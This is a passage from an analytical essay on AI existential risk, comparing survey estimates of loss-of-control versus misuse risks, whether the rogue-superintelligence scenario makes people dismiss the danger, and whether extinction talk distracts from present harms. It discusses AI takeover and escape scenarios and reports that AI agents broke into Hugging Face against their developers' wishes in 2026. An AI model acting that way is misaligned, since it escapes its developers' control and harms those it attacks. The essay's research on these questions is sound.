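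The categories are also less distinct than the table suggests. Clarke and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. Clarke agreed that the instructions should have dealt with such cases, and one respondent remembered being unsure whether to include them. So some of the share for war might reflect wars that happen because aligned AI wasn't available, rather than wars that AI helps cause.

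Most respondents (69%) had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that people had come to think something else would happen first, rather than that they had lost faith in the scenario. Suppose somebody expects a devastating war in 2040 and, if humanity avoids it, a rogue superintelligence in 2050. She would give nearly all of the probability to war, even though preventing the war would only delay the catastrophe by ten years.

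The respondents answered more than two years before the release of ChatGPT and almost six years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their answers show what one small community believed in 2020, and many respondents may have changed their minds since.

### Six per cent and six per cent

In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay contest about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which one entry defined as AI that can do all economically valuable mental work as well as a human professional. The entrants estimated that if somebody builds AGI by 2070, the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control is about 6%. They put the chance of any existential catastrophe related to AGI at about 12%.

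The entrants started with forecasts from users of Metaculus, a forecasting website. Those users gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that a global catastrophe, if one happened, would be due to a failure of AI. Multiplying the two gives about 17%. The entrants divided this by 65%, their figure for the chance of AGI by 2070, to get a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI exists by then.

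To split up the 26%, they imagined 16 kinds of future by combining four pairs of conditions: competition is intense or mild, AI improves quickly or slowly, one system dominates or several do, and the systems are aligned or misaligned. For each kind, they guessed how likely it was, how often a catastrophe there would involve loss of control, and how often humanity would be able to recover. Adding everything up gave these results, which don't sum exactly because of rounding.

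| | Loss of control | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity can't recover | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity can recover | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

Loss of control causes about a third of the catastrophes in this model but almost half of the existential ones, because the entrants thought it much harder to recover from. In their estimates, about 63% of loss-of-control catastrophes are permanent, compared with about 35% of the rest.

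This method's advantage is that the paths share one total, so nobody can make one danger look larger without making another look smaller. But the total is doubtful, because the Metaculus question is about mass death within five years, which a bloodless coup or a slow handover to machines wouldn't involve. Yet the entrants divided the 26% among outcomes that included permanent totalitarianism.

The near tie also depends on how they divided the two categories. They put the erosion of human values under competitive pressure, which is close to gradual disempowerment, in the "everything else" column. Moving 0.2 percentage points from that column to loss of control would make loss of control the larger category. But they would count a nuclear war entirely as loss of control if a misaligned system had led states into it by degrading public debate.

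All the probabilities in the model are the entrants' own guesses. They gave single figures without ranges and admitted they hadn't had time to test their claims rigorously. Their 6% for loss of control is close to Carlsmith's original 5%, but they had read his report, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

### Why the big surveys don't give a share

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the future of the field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. These surveys are far larger than Clarke's, and their respondents are published AI researchers rather than specialists in AI's dangers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round, in which each respondent saw only one of three versions of a question about extinction.

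One version of the question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, which covers every path. Another gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which seems to single out loss of control. Subtracting the second answer from the first may not show how much risk comes from everything else.

The median answer was 5% to the general question and 10% to the one about control, so subtracting the second from the first would give a negative number. Yet loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The two groups answered much alike, with 47% of the first and 51% of the second giving at least 10%. Such a small difference could be due to chance, and when most people answer in round numbers, it can be enough to move the median from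 5% to 10%. Naming a specific cause may also make a disaster easier to imagine, and so seem more likely.

The same survey asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. About 73% of respondents thought that dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same proportion thought so about authoritarian rulers using it to control their people. The two scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals ranked seventh and tenth by extreme concern. This ranking is weak evidence against treating loss of control as the central existential risk, because false information such as deepfakes came top, at 86%, and hardly anyone thinks deepfakes are the likeliest way for humanity to end. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the answers don't distinguish between what is likely and what would be disastrous.

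Results from the December 2024 round came out only in September 2026. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*, on the Czech site SMARTmania, reports that 1,489 answers gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18% for extinction or permanent severe disempowerment. These figures are also totals, so they don't show which path respondents had in mind.

Other recent surveys come closer to comparing the dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports which three of 24 risks each expert in an international study was most concerned about for 2025 to 2030. Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%). Random choices would have given each risk an average of 12.5%, so even the leading concerns were only about twice as popular as chance. "Dangerous capabilities", at 21.6%, could involve loss of control or human misuse,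 since either the AI system or a terrorist could use an ability to design viruses. The experts were again choosing what worried them over five years, which may differ from what they think could end humanity.

In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in existential risk work answered a question about where more resources should go. Surprisingly for a group that has mostly worried about misaligned AI, 43 wanted more effort on scenarios in which people use AI to seize power, while on average respondents wanted slightly less on takeover by misaligned AI. They may not consider a coup more likely, since at least one respondent mainly favoured whichever dangers seemed most neglected. A critic complained that the organisers had invited like-minded people and then recommended essays about human takeover to them. The organisers replied that attendees' votes had helped bring those essays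 to the top.

### Who answers, and how anyone could check

People who volunteer their opinions about existential risk are unlikely to be typical. Before a public discussion of AI existential risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, though the questions were also worded differently and AI had advanced since the 2023 survey.

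Selection bias can also arise when people decline to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to join the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics did the same, the totals are too high. The effect on each path's share is harder to predict, because people who doubt that machines will seek power may still worry about engineered pandemics.

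No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so we can't judge forecasters by how often they have correctly predicted which path leads to one. The nearest substitute is their record on shorter-term questions. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues summarise, people with excellent records on such questions put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while specialists in existential risk put it at 4.75%. Nobody knows whether skill at predicting next year's events helps with a question like this one.

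### What happens to one danger when people fix another

A funder couldn't decide what to work on from these shares alone, even if they were perfectly accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that the 6% and 6% split is right, and that researchers then solve technical alignment so completely that loss of control can't happen.

| Effect of aligned systems on the other dangers | Risk that remains |
|---|---|
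| None | 6% |
| They halve them, for instance by helping to detect pathogens and negotiate treaties | 3% |
| They double them, because more people now have powerful systems that obey | 12% |

In the last case the researchers have eliminated half of the original risk and the total is exactly what it was before.

Call the risk from loss of control *L* and the risk from everything else *N*. If alignment work removes a fraction *c* of the first and multiplies the second by *k*, the total becomes (1 − *c*)*L* + *kN*, which is lower than before as long as *k* is less than 1 + *cL*/*N*. If the two risks are equal, a complete solution to loss of control reduces the total risk unless it at least doubles the other dangers. If the work solves only half the problem, a 50% increase in the other dangers is enough to cancel the benefit. But if nine of the twelve percentage points came from loss of control,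 the other dangers would have to quadruple to cancel the benefit of a complete solution.

The shares matter because a larger share for loss of control leaves more room for harmful side effects. But *k* can't be calculated from them. It could be above or below one, depending on who gets the aligned systems, what those systems refuse to do, and whether they help defenders more than attackers.

The dependence also runs in the other direction. A treaty that slowed a race between two states would make war less likely and give researchers more time to test their systems. A reader of the 2020 survey used its shares to estimate the value of different kinds of work, and concluded that improving cooperation would be about half as valuable as the hardest alignment research. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this, partly because better cooperation would probably reduce both war and catastrophic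 misalignment. He recommended comparing specific plans instead.

Restricting the most capable models to a few companies is one such plan. It would make it harder for a cult to get help with a pathogen, but easier for someone inside one of those companies to seize power. Both dangers belong to the "everything else" column, so the estimate there could stay at 6% even if the danger people most needed to prepare for shifted from a pathogen to a seizure of power.

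## Whether the rogue-machine scenario leads people to dismiss the risk

Nielsen thinks the rogue-superintelligence scenario often makes people take existential risk from AI less seriously. He argues that people are used to technology that humans ultimately control, so many find it hard to believe that a machine could escape. Having rejected that story, they may reject existential risk from AI altogether. If he is wrong, the scenario might still be the best one for getting people to take the risk seriously, even if a rogue superintelligence accounted for only half of it.

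This argument includes a logical claim, that doubts about a rogue machine don't justify dismissing the whole risk, and an empirical claim, that many people dismiss it because of those doubts. The empirical claim suggests that these people would take the risk more seriously if they had heard about it in another form.

### When one doubt is enough

The reasoning Nielsen objects to has two lines:

1. AI systems will not escape human control.
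2. Therefore AI poses no existential risk.

The second line doesn't follow from the first, because obedient systems might help a cult make a pathogen or a president abolish elections. Someone who accepted the 2023 contest essay's estimates but thought loss of control was impossible would still put the chance of existential catastrophe at 6% if anyone builds AGI by 2070.

Rejecting the rogue-machine scenario doesn't rule out other paths to catastrophe. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) gives several arguments that don't require a machine to escape control. Some concern dangerous inventions or destructive competition. Another is that AI might give one group enough power to create a future that everyone else would hate. A Christian and a radical environmentalist can support the same clean-air law today, but either might be horrified by the world the other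 would build with unlimited power.

Grace and Young also list objections to these arguments. For example, people might invent a catastrophic technology and never use it, and anything that empowers people could empower a group with unusual values. A sceptic who found such objections convincing could reasonably dismiss the whole risk, but doubting the rogue-machine scenario isn't enough reason to do so.

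The inference is also much stronger if people doubt superintelligence itself. Someone who thinks no machine will ever far outperform humans can reject both Nielsen's argument and MIRI's, since both assume that somebody builds one. Weaker AI would still pose dangers, such as the accumulating harms Kasirzadeh describes. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a long way off has a reason to worry later, but not to put the risk at zero.

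Some reasons to doubt the rogue-machine scenario are also reasons to doubt other dangers from AI. If people would never trust machines with important decisions, a rogue system would struggle to gain power, but so would a president who wanted to replace the army with machines. So we need to know why a sceptic doubts the scenario before we can tell whether they have made the mistake Nielsen describes.

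### The reasons prominent sceptics give

Nielsen names only one person put off by the rogue-machine scenario, the psychologist Steven Pinker. He describes Pinker as otherwise sympathetic to concerns about existential risk, but irritated by the "paperclip" problem, in which a superintelligence told to make paper clips takes over the world's resources to do it. This fits Nielsen's claim, but irritation with one thought experiment doesn't show whether Pinker would have been more worried if he had heard about engineered pathogens first.

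Other well-known sceptics doubt that the danger is near. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun saying in 2024 that general intelligence will take "years, maybe decades". It also repeats a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng in 2015, which compares worrying about existential risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun's doubts also seem to involve control, since Nielsen responds to his remarks by asking whose control "our" control would be.

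A critic quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) says the science writer Michael Shermer thinks a dangerous breakthrough is unlikely and expects existing safety work to protect us if one happens. The critic replies that such work exists only because some people took the risk seriously. Nielsen also counts the investor Marc Andreessen among those who dismiss the risk, citing his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, but doesn't discuss its reasoning.

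| Reason for doubt | Who has given it | Is it about control? | Does it also apply to obedient systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence isn't coming soon | LeCun, Ng, Shermer | No | Yes, though it mainly postpones the danger |
| Machines won't have a drive for power | A common reply, according to Nielsen | Yes | No |
| People will stay in control or switch the machines off | LeCun, and a common reply | Yes | No |
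| Safety work and institutions will cope | Shermer, and a common reply | Partly | Yes, if they can also stop human attackers |

Two of the four reasons are directly about control, and a third is partly about it. But the named sceptics most often cite doubt about timing, which would apply to obedient machines as well as rogue ones. Most of this evidence is short, second-hand remarks, so these sceptics may have further reasons.

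Nielsen also answers the reasons about control. He points out that the Soviet Union built a system, Dead Hand, to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if its leaders were killed, so people have already given machines the authority to end the world. He also doubts that we could "simply turn off" a harmful AI system. Facebook, for example, would be hard to turn off even if we decided it did more harm than good, because powerful interests now depend on it. If he is right, the reasons about control are weak grounds for dismissing even the rogue-machine scenario.

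The Brookings essay is a useful test case because its argument is longer. It describes the existential threat as a superintelligence with badly specified goals. Superintelligent tools that do what we ask would seem to be "all upside and without risk", it suggests, until we notice that nobody has solved alignment. It never considers what a malicious owner might do with such a tool, which is just the kind of omission Nielsen complains about. But the essay accepts that a misaligned superintelligence would be extremely dangerous. It gives the problem low priority because it thinks superintelligence is remote, and that reason would apply equally to an obedient one. Hearing Nielsen's argument might have added a danger to the essay without changing its conclusion. (It came out in July 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.)

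Nielsen's own essay contains some evidence against a simple version of his claim, since people still disagree about the risk when the story has no rogue machine. He works through five objections to the scenario in which a cult asks a superintelligence for a pathogen, and none of them is that machines won't go rogue. Some people doubt that such a virus is possible, for example, or say that the cult could find the information online anyway. He also mentions an acquaintance he respects enormously who thinks it extremely unlikely that we live in a vulnerable world.

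He suggests other reasons people dismiss the risk. Existential risk sounds strange, and thinking about mass death is unpleasant. People without training in biology or computer security may struggle to judge the scenarios, and many people stand to gain money or status from AI. Each of these could make someone dismiss an engineered pandemic as easily as a rogue machine.

### A survey of AI experts

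Field (2025) asked experts about their reasons more systematically in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

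Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

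So beliefs about control and beliefs about the overall danger are correlated, as Nielsen would expect, but that doesn't show which belief came first. An engineer who thinks the risk is exaggerated because progress will be slow might also agree, when asked, that we can turn the machines off.

Many experts don't seem to make the inference. In the survey, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% must have agreed with both, since the figures add up to 114%. Worrying about a catastrophe is weaker than expecting an existential one, but these respondents had not dismissed the subject.

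A few written answers are more explicit. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent said it was that the risk comes from "rogue AI" and not from slow, accumulating harms to society. Another was more worried about corporations using AI unethically than about evil machines. Both had rejected the rogue-machine scenario and focused on another danger, as Nielsen wants people to do. Field published only a selection of the answers, so we can't tell how common this was.

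Field's own explanation is that many experts don't know the arguments. Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the others.

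People who knew more about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in answers, and it doesn't show that the knowledge changed anyone's mind. Part of the correlation may come from the safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship on AI risk. They know the term because they work on the subject, and many presumably chose that work because they were already worried.

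Field thinks cartoonish versions of the danger, such as the *Terminator* films, may contribute to scepticism about it, a view close to Nielsen's. But Field would explain the concepts behind the rogue-machine scenario more clearly, whereas Nielsen would rather talk about the power that machines confer.

The survey also included a small experiment, in which Field randomly assigned each participant one of four passages and measured their opinions before and after reading it. One passage, by Stuart Russell, was about alignment. Another came from an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, which warns mainly about other dangerous technologies, so it is closer to Nielsen's argument. The third was a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk.

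None of the passages clearly changed people's minds, though readers found Russell's the most convincing. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, Field could probably have detected only a very large difference between them.

### What the public says it fears

Members of the public who are unconvinced of the risk often say that other things matter more. In a 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of people agreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common reason for disagreeing, mentioned by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities were more important, particularly climate change. This differs from finding rogue machines implausible, although somebody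 who found them implausible might well rank them below climate change.

Travis M., in *What concerns people about AI?*, describes a study in which 403 Americans rated 16 possible problems in October 2025. Misinformation, including deepfakes, caused the most concern, followed by scams. The ranking of the four problems closest to this dispute was:

| Problem | Rank out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Governments or other powerful groups using AI for authoritarian control | 3 |
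| Concentration of power in the hands of those who own the best AI | 5 |
| People handing over more and more control to AI | 7 |
| Superintelligence | 13 |

The differences between neighbouring ranks are mostly too small to rely on, but participants were clearly more worried about authoritarian control than about superintelligence. This suggests that Nielsen would find a receptive audience for warnings about who holds power. But participants rated how concerned they were, not how likely each problem was to end humanity or ruin its future. Someone can worry about facial recognition without imagining a permanent dictatorship. Average concern about superintelligence was still above "somewhat concerned", so its low rank doesn't mean that people dismissed it.

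About half of the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, while the others also read a longer description with examples. Those who read the longer version were more concerned by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If extra detail has so little effect, changing the scenario might not have much effect either. But most participants said they already knew at least a moderate amount about AI, so their opinions may have been fairly settled.

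### Which messages persuade

In the same month, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared messages more directly in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans, four at a time. Participants picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk came last.

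Of the findings in these studies, the gap between the last two comes closest to supporting Nielsen, since people can use obedient AI to make weapons. But the study measured what would move people to act, and someone can believe in a danger without signing a petition about it. Trippenbach and colleagues chose that question because they work for advocacy and communications organisations that want to mobilise the public. The weapons messages may also have done well because they were more concrete, or because international security was in the news.

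Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons why people find the risk of extinction hard to take seriously. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Science fiction helps them picture a machine takeover, but may leave them thinking that it happens only in films. Only this last reason is specific to rogue machines. The others would also apply to a pathogen that could kill everyone, which would be nearly as unfamiliar. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people think about AI.

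The rogue-machine scenario did persuade some of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. MIRI's Nate Soares summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with a physicist. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, reports that 89 people answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. The mean rose by only about six percentage points, partly because most people didn't change their answer.

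Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them, but that is too few people to show a pattern. If hearing about a rogue machine usually made newcomers dismiss the risk, we would expect some of those 15 to have become less worried. But they had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and people who find the idea absurd probably didn't come. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous.

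### After the agents broke out

The break-ins of 2026 gave campaigners a real example of machines acting against their developers' wishes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that listened to messages about AI in July and August. The July message was that people should worry about catastrophes because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

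In August the researchers replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. They stopped seeing catastrophic risks as far-fetched, even though the story reminded them of *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

The August script warned about AI acting alone and about people using AI to cause catastrophes or gain control over others. A story about machines out of control therefore seems to have made dangers from people more believable too, nearly the reverse of what Nielsen fears. The evidence is weak because Engagious gives no figures, focus groups don't represent the population, and the researchers changed other parts of the script at the same time.

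We know of no representative poll that asked the same question about these dangers before and after the break-ins, so it is unclear whether public opinion has moved. Most of the focus-group participants hadn't heard of the attack weeks after it happened, which suggests that any early change was limited.

### The case for telling the story anyway

Many people now working on AI safety became interested in it through the rogue-machine scenario. Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger moved members of the AI safety community to act, though they think such people are unusual. Even Nielsen, who disagrees with researchers in the field, traces the emphasis on alignment to arguments by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Without the scenario, there might be far fewer of these researchers. But we can't judge its overall effect from the people it persuaded, because the people it put off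 didn't join the field.

Campaigners still rely on the rogue-machine scenario. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where makers of videos about romance novels and climate change got advice on warning their audiences about rogue AI.

Nielsen's alternative could be harder to communicate. "Power" is abstract, and he has good reason not to describe the most dangerous pathogens in detail, though concrete examples could help. People who have already rejected the rogue-machine scenario might also suspect a trick when they hear that the real danger is people with powerful AI, because the conclusion stays the same while the argument changes. That is a reason to mention several dangers from the start, as Bengio (2024) does when he lists misuse and concentrated power among the risks of the race to build advanced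 AI.

### An experiment that would test the claim

We know of no study that has directly tested whether the rogue-machine story causes people to dismiss existential risk. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a design researchers could adapt. Its participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of articles, and answered again. One packet emphasised severe risks to society, to check whether a single reading session could change people's views at all.

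To test Nielsen's claim, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups and give each group two texts:

| Group | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| A | An article about AI with no catastrophe | Another article of the same kind |
| B | A rogue superintelligence kills everyone | An article with no catastrophe |
| C | An article with no catastrophe | People kill everyone with the help of obedient AI |
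| D | A rogue superintelligence kills everyone | People kill everyone with the help of obedient AI |

Everyone would estimate the total chance of an existential catastrophe from AI before and after reading. If B's estimates fell relative to A's, that would show that the rogue-machine scenario makes people take the risk less seriously. If D ended up less worried than C, that would show that hearing about the rogue machine first makes people less receptive to the other danger. A difference between B and C alone would show only that one story is more persuasive than the other, which is a weaker claim than Nielsen's.

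The catastrophe texts would need to be equally long, detailed and well written, or the researchers might measure the quality of the writing instead. They should also ask participants beforehand whether machines could escape human control, because Nielsen's claim is about people who doubt it. Reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who take the risk seriously would require nearly 400 of these doubters in each group, compared with the 22 or so people who read each of Field's passages.

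Even a large study could probably test only the effect of hearing the rogue-machine story again, not of hearing it for the first time, because nearly everyone has already seen or heard of a film in which machines turn on humanity.

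## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from other dangers

A scenario that persuades people could still do harm if it takes up attention that other dangers need. Critics use the word "distraction" for two different complaints. The more common one is that talk of existential risk distracts from harm AI already does through surveillance, discrimination or disinformation. The other, which is closer to Nielsen's, is that talk of rogue AI distracts from other ways AI could end humanity or ruin its future. If a parliament dropped a privacy bill to make time for engineered pandemics, that would support the first complaint but not the second. Most of the research concerns the first complaint.

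### Finite attention

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain how the first kind of distraction might work. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose which work to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole public debate can turn to a single subject. Extinction is so terrible that it may attract far more attention than its probability justifies.

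They consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence very unlikely, partly because the machine would need people to make its chips and run its power stations until the whole economy was automated. They compare it to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity. Societies spend relatively little on that danger because it is improbable and problems like climate change are more pressing. They don't want research on existential risk from AI to stop, but they object to making that risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as the 2023 statement on extinction proposed.

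Richards and colleagues also claim that putting existential risk first may weaken work on known harms, but that putting known harms first doesn't weaken work on existential risk. Limited attention can't explain this difference, since time spent on biased hiring software also leaves less time for preventing extinction. Their claim depends on their belief that work on present problems protects against future ones. For example, they think that teaching people to resist AI-assisted scams is the best available preparation for a superintelligence that manipulates people. That may be true of manipulation, but it's harder to see how work on biased hiring software would help anyone control a superintelligence.

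In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors compared talk of an AI doomsday to "a magician's sleight of hand", according to Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024). They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine suits technology companies because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion.

Price, a philosopher, replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might end the species. Anyone who ignores the danger must therefore be extremely sure of being right, and he doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be that sure.

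This is a good reason to pay some attention to extinction, as Richards and colleagues accept, but it doesn't establish how much, or whether other work suffers. Much of the dispute is about probability. Someone who puts the chance of a rogue superintelligence at one in a million will see almost any money spent on it as a distraction, while someone who puts it at one in ten may see work on biased hiring software as the distraction.

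### What the argument has to assume

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the first complaint as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

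For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Executives in other industries have long influenced policy too, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

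The second premise assumes that all AI dangers compete for a fixed supply of attention. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, and exceptions are easy to imagine. A legislator who hires an adviser because she is worried about extinction can also ask that adviser about facial recognition. Someone reading about rogue machines might otherwise have been reading about sport. But Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data might do a lot for fairness but little to prevent an existential catastrophe.

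Their case is persuasive against the claim that present harms have dropped off the agenda, but weaker against the claim that they get less attention than they otherwise would. They point out that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, and that its organisations continued to receive funding. But interest in almost everything about AI was growing. If an organisation's income rose by 20% in a year when it would otherwise have risen by 50%, it has lost money to a competing cause even though its accounts look healthy. The example of Newsom's veto has also dated, since California enacted a law covering catastrophic risks the following year. (People on both sides have employers with a stake in the argument. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.)

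The strongest example in the *Noema* essay is a conflict between policy aims. Restricting the release of open models might help prevent a rogue system from spreading, but Richards and colleagues point out that it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. A government would have to choose between those aims even if it had unlimited time and attention.

### Headlines about doomsday

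Hoes and Gilardi tested the first complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The participants were American, apart from 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Each of three groups read five headlines with short opening texts, about either AI's existential risk, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

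Reading about existential risk made people rate AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing a catastrophe, on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing those harms.

The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests some differences will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the 0.42-point difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance.

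Participants did not have to choose between dangers, because they could rate all of them highly. Someone who rates both extinction and disinformation nine out of ten may still have time to campaign about only one. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, which is closer to a choice, but their short article reports only the ratings. Reading five headlines is also very different from seeing years of news coverage.

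A larger limitation is that the experiments measured public concern, whereas the complaint is largely about budgets and laws. A few officials and funders could neglect present harms even if the public worried about them as much as ever. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether institutions are distracted. It contrasts this evidence with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around harms researchers have already documented.

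Experts, at least, still worry about present harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 22.1% of the experts put disinformation and influence among their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030, close behind weapons and the centralisation of power, and 21.6% chose the loss of consensus reality. We don't have answers to the same question from before 2023, so we can't tell whether these concerns have dropped in priority. On the first complaint, the direct evidence counts against the claim that the public has been distracted, but nobody has properly tested whether institutions have been.

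### Where the money goes

Researchers could test the second complaint with a small change to Hoes and Gilardi's design, by checking whether headlines about machines escaping control make people less concerned about engineered pandemics or permanent dictatorship. We know of no study that has done this, so the available evidence is mostly about where people put their money and time.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work and also funds protection against pandemics. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals. The last column is calculated from them.

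| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity | Biosecurity's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 15% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 16% |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected for the year | Over $150 million by September | Not comparable |

Biosecurity received much less than AI, but its grants more than doubled in a year and its share of funding barely changed. Growing concern about AI therefore doesn't seem to have displaced concern about pathogens. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, favoured AI more heavily. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts its grants at about $29 million for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity. Neither comparison includes government spending on disease surveillance and vaccines, so neither shows how much society spends overall on protection against pandemics.

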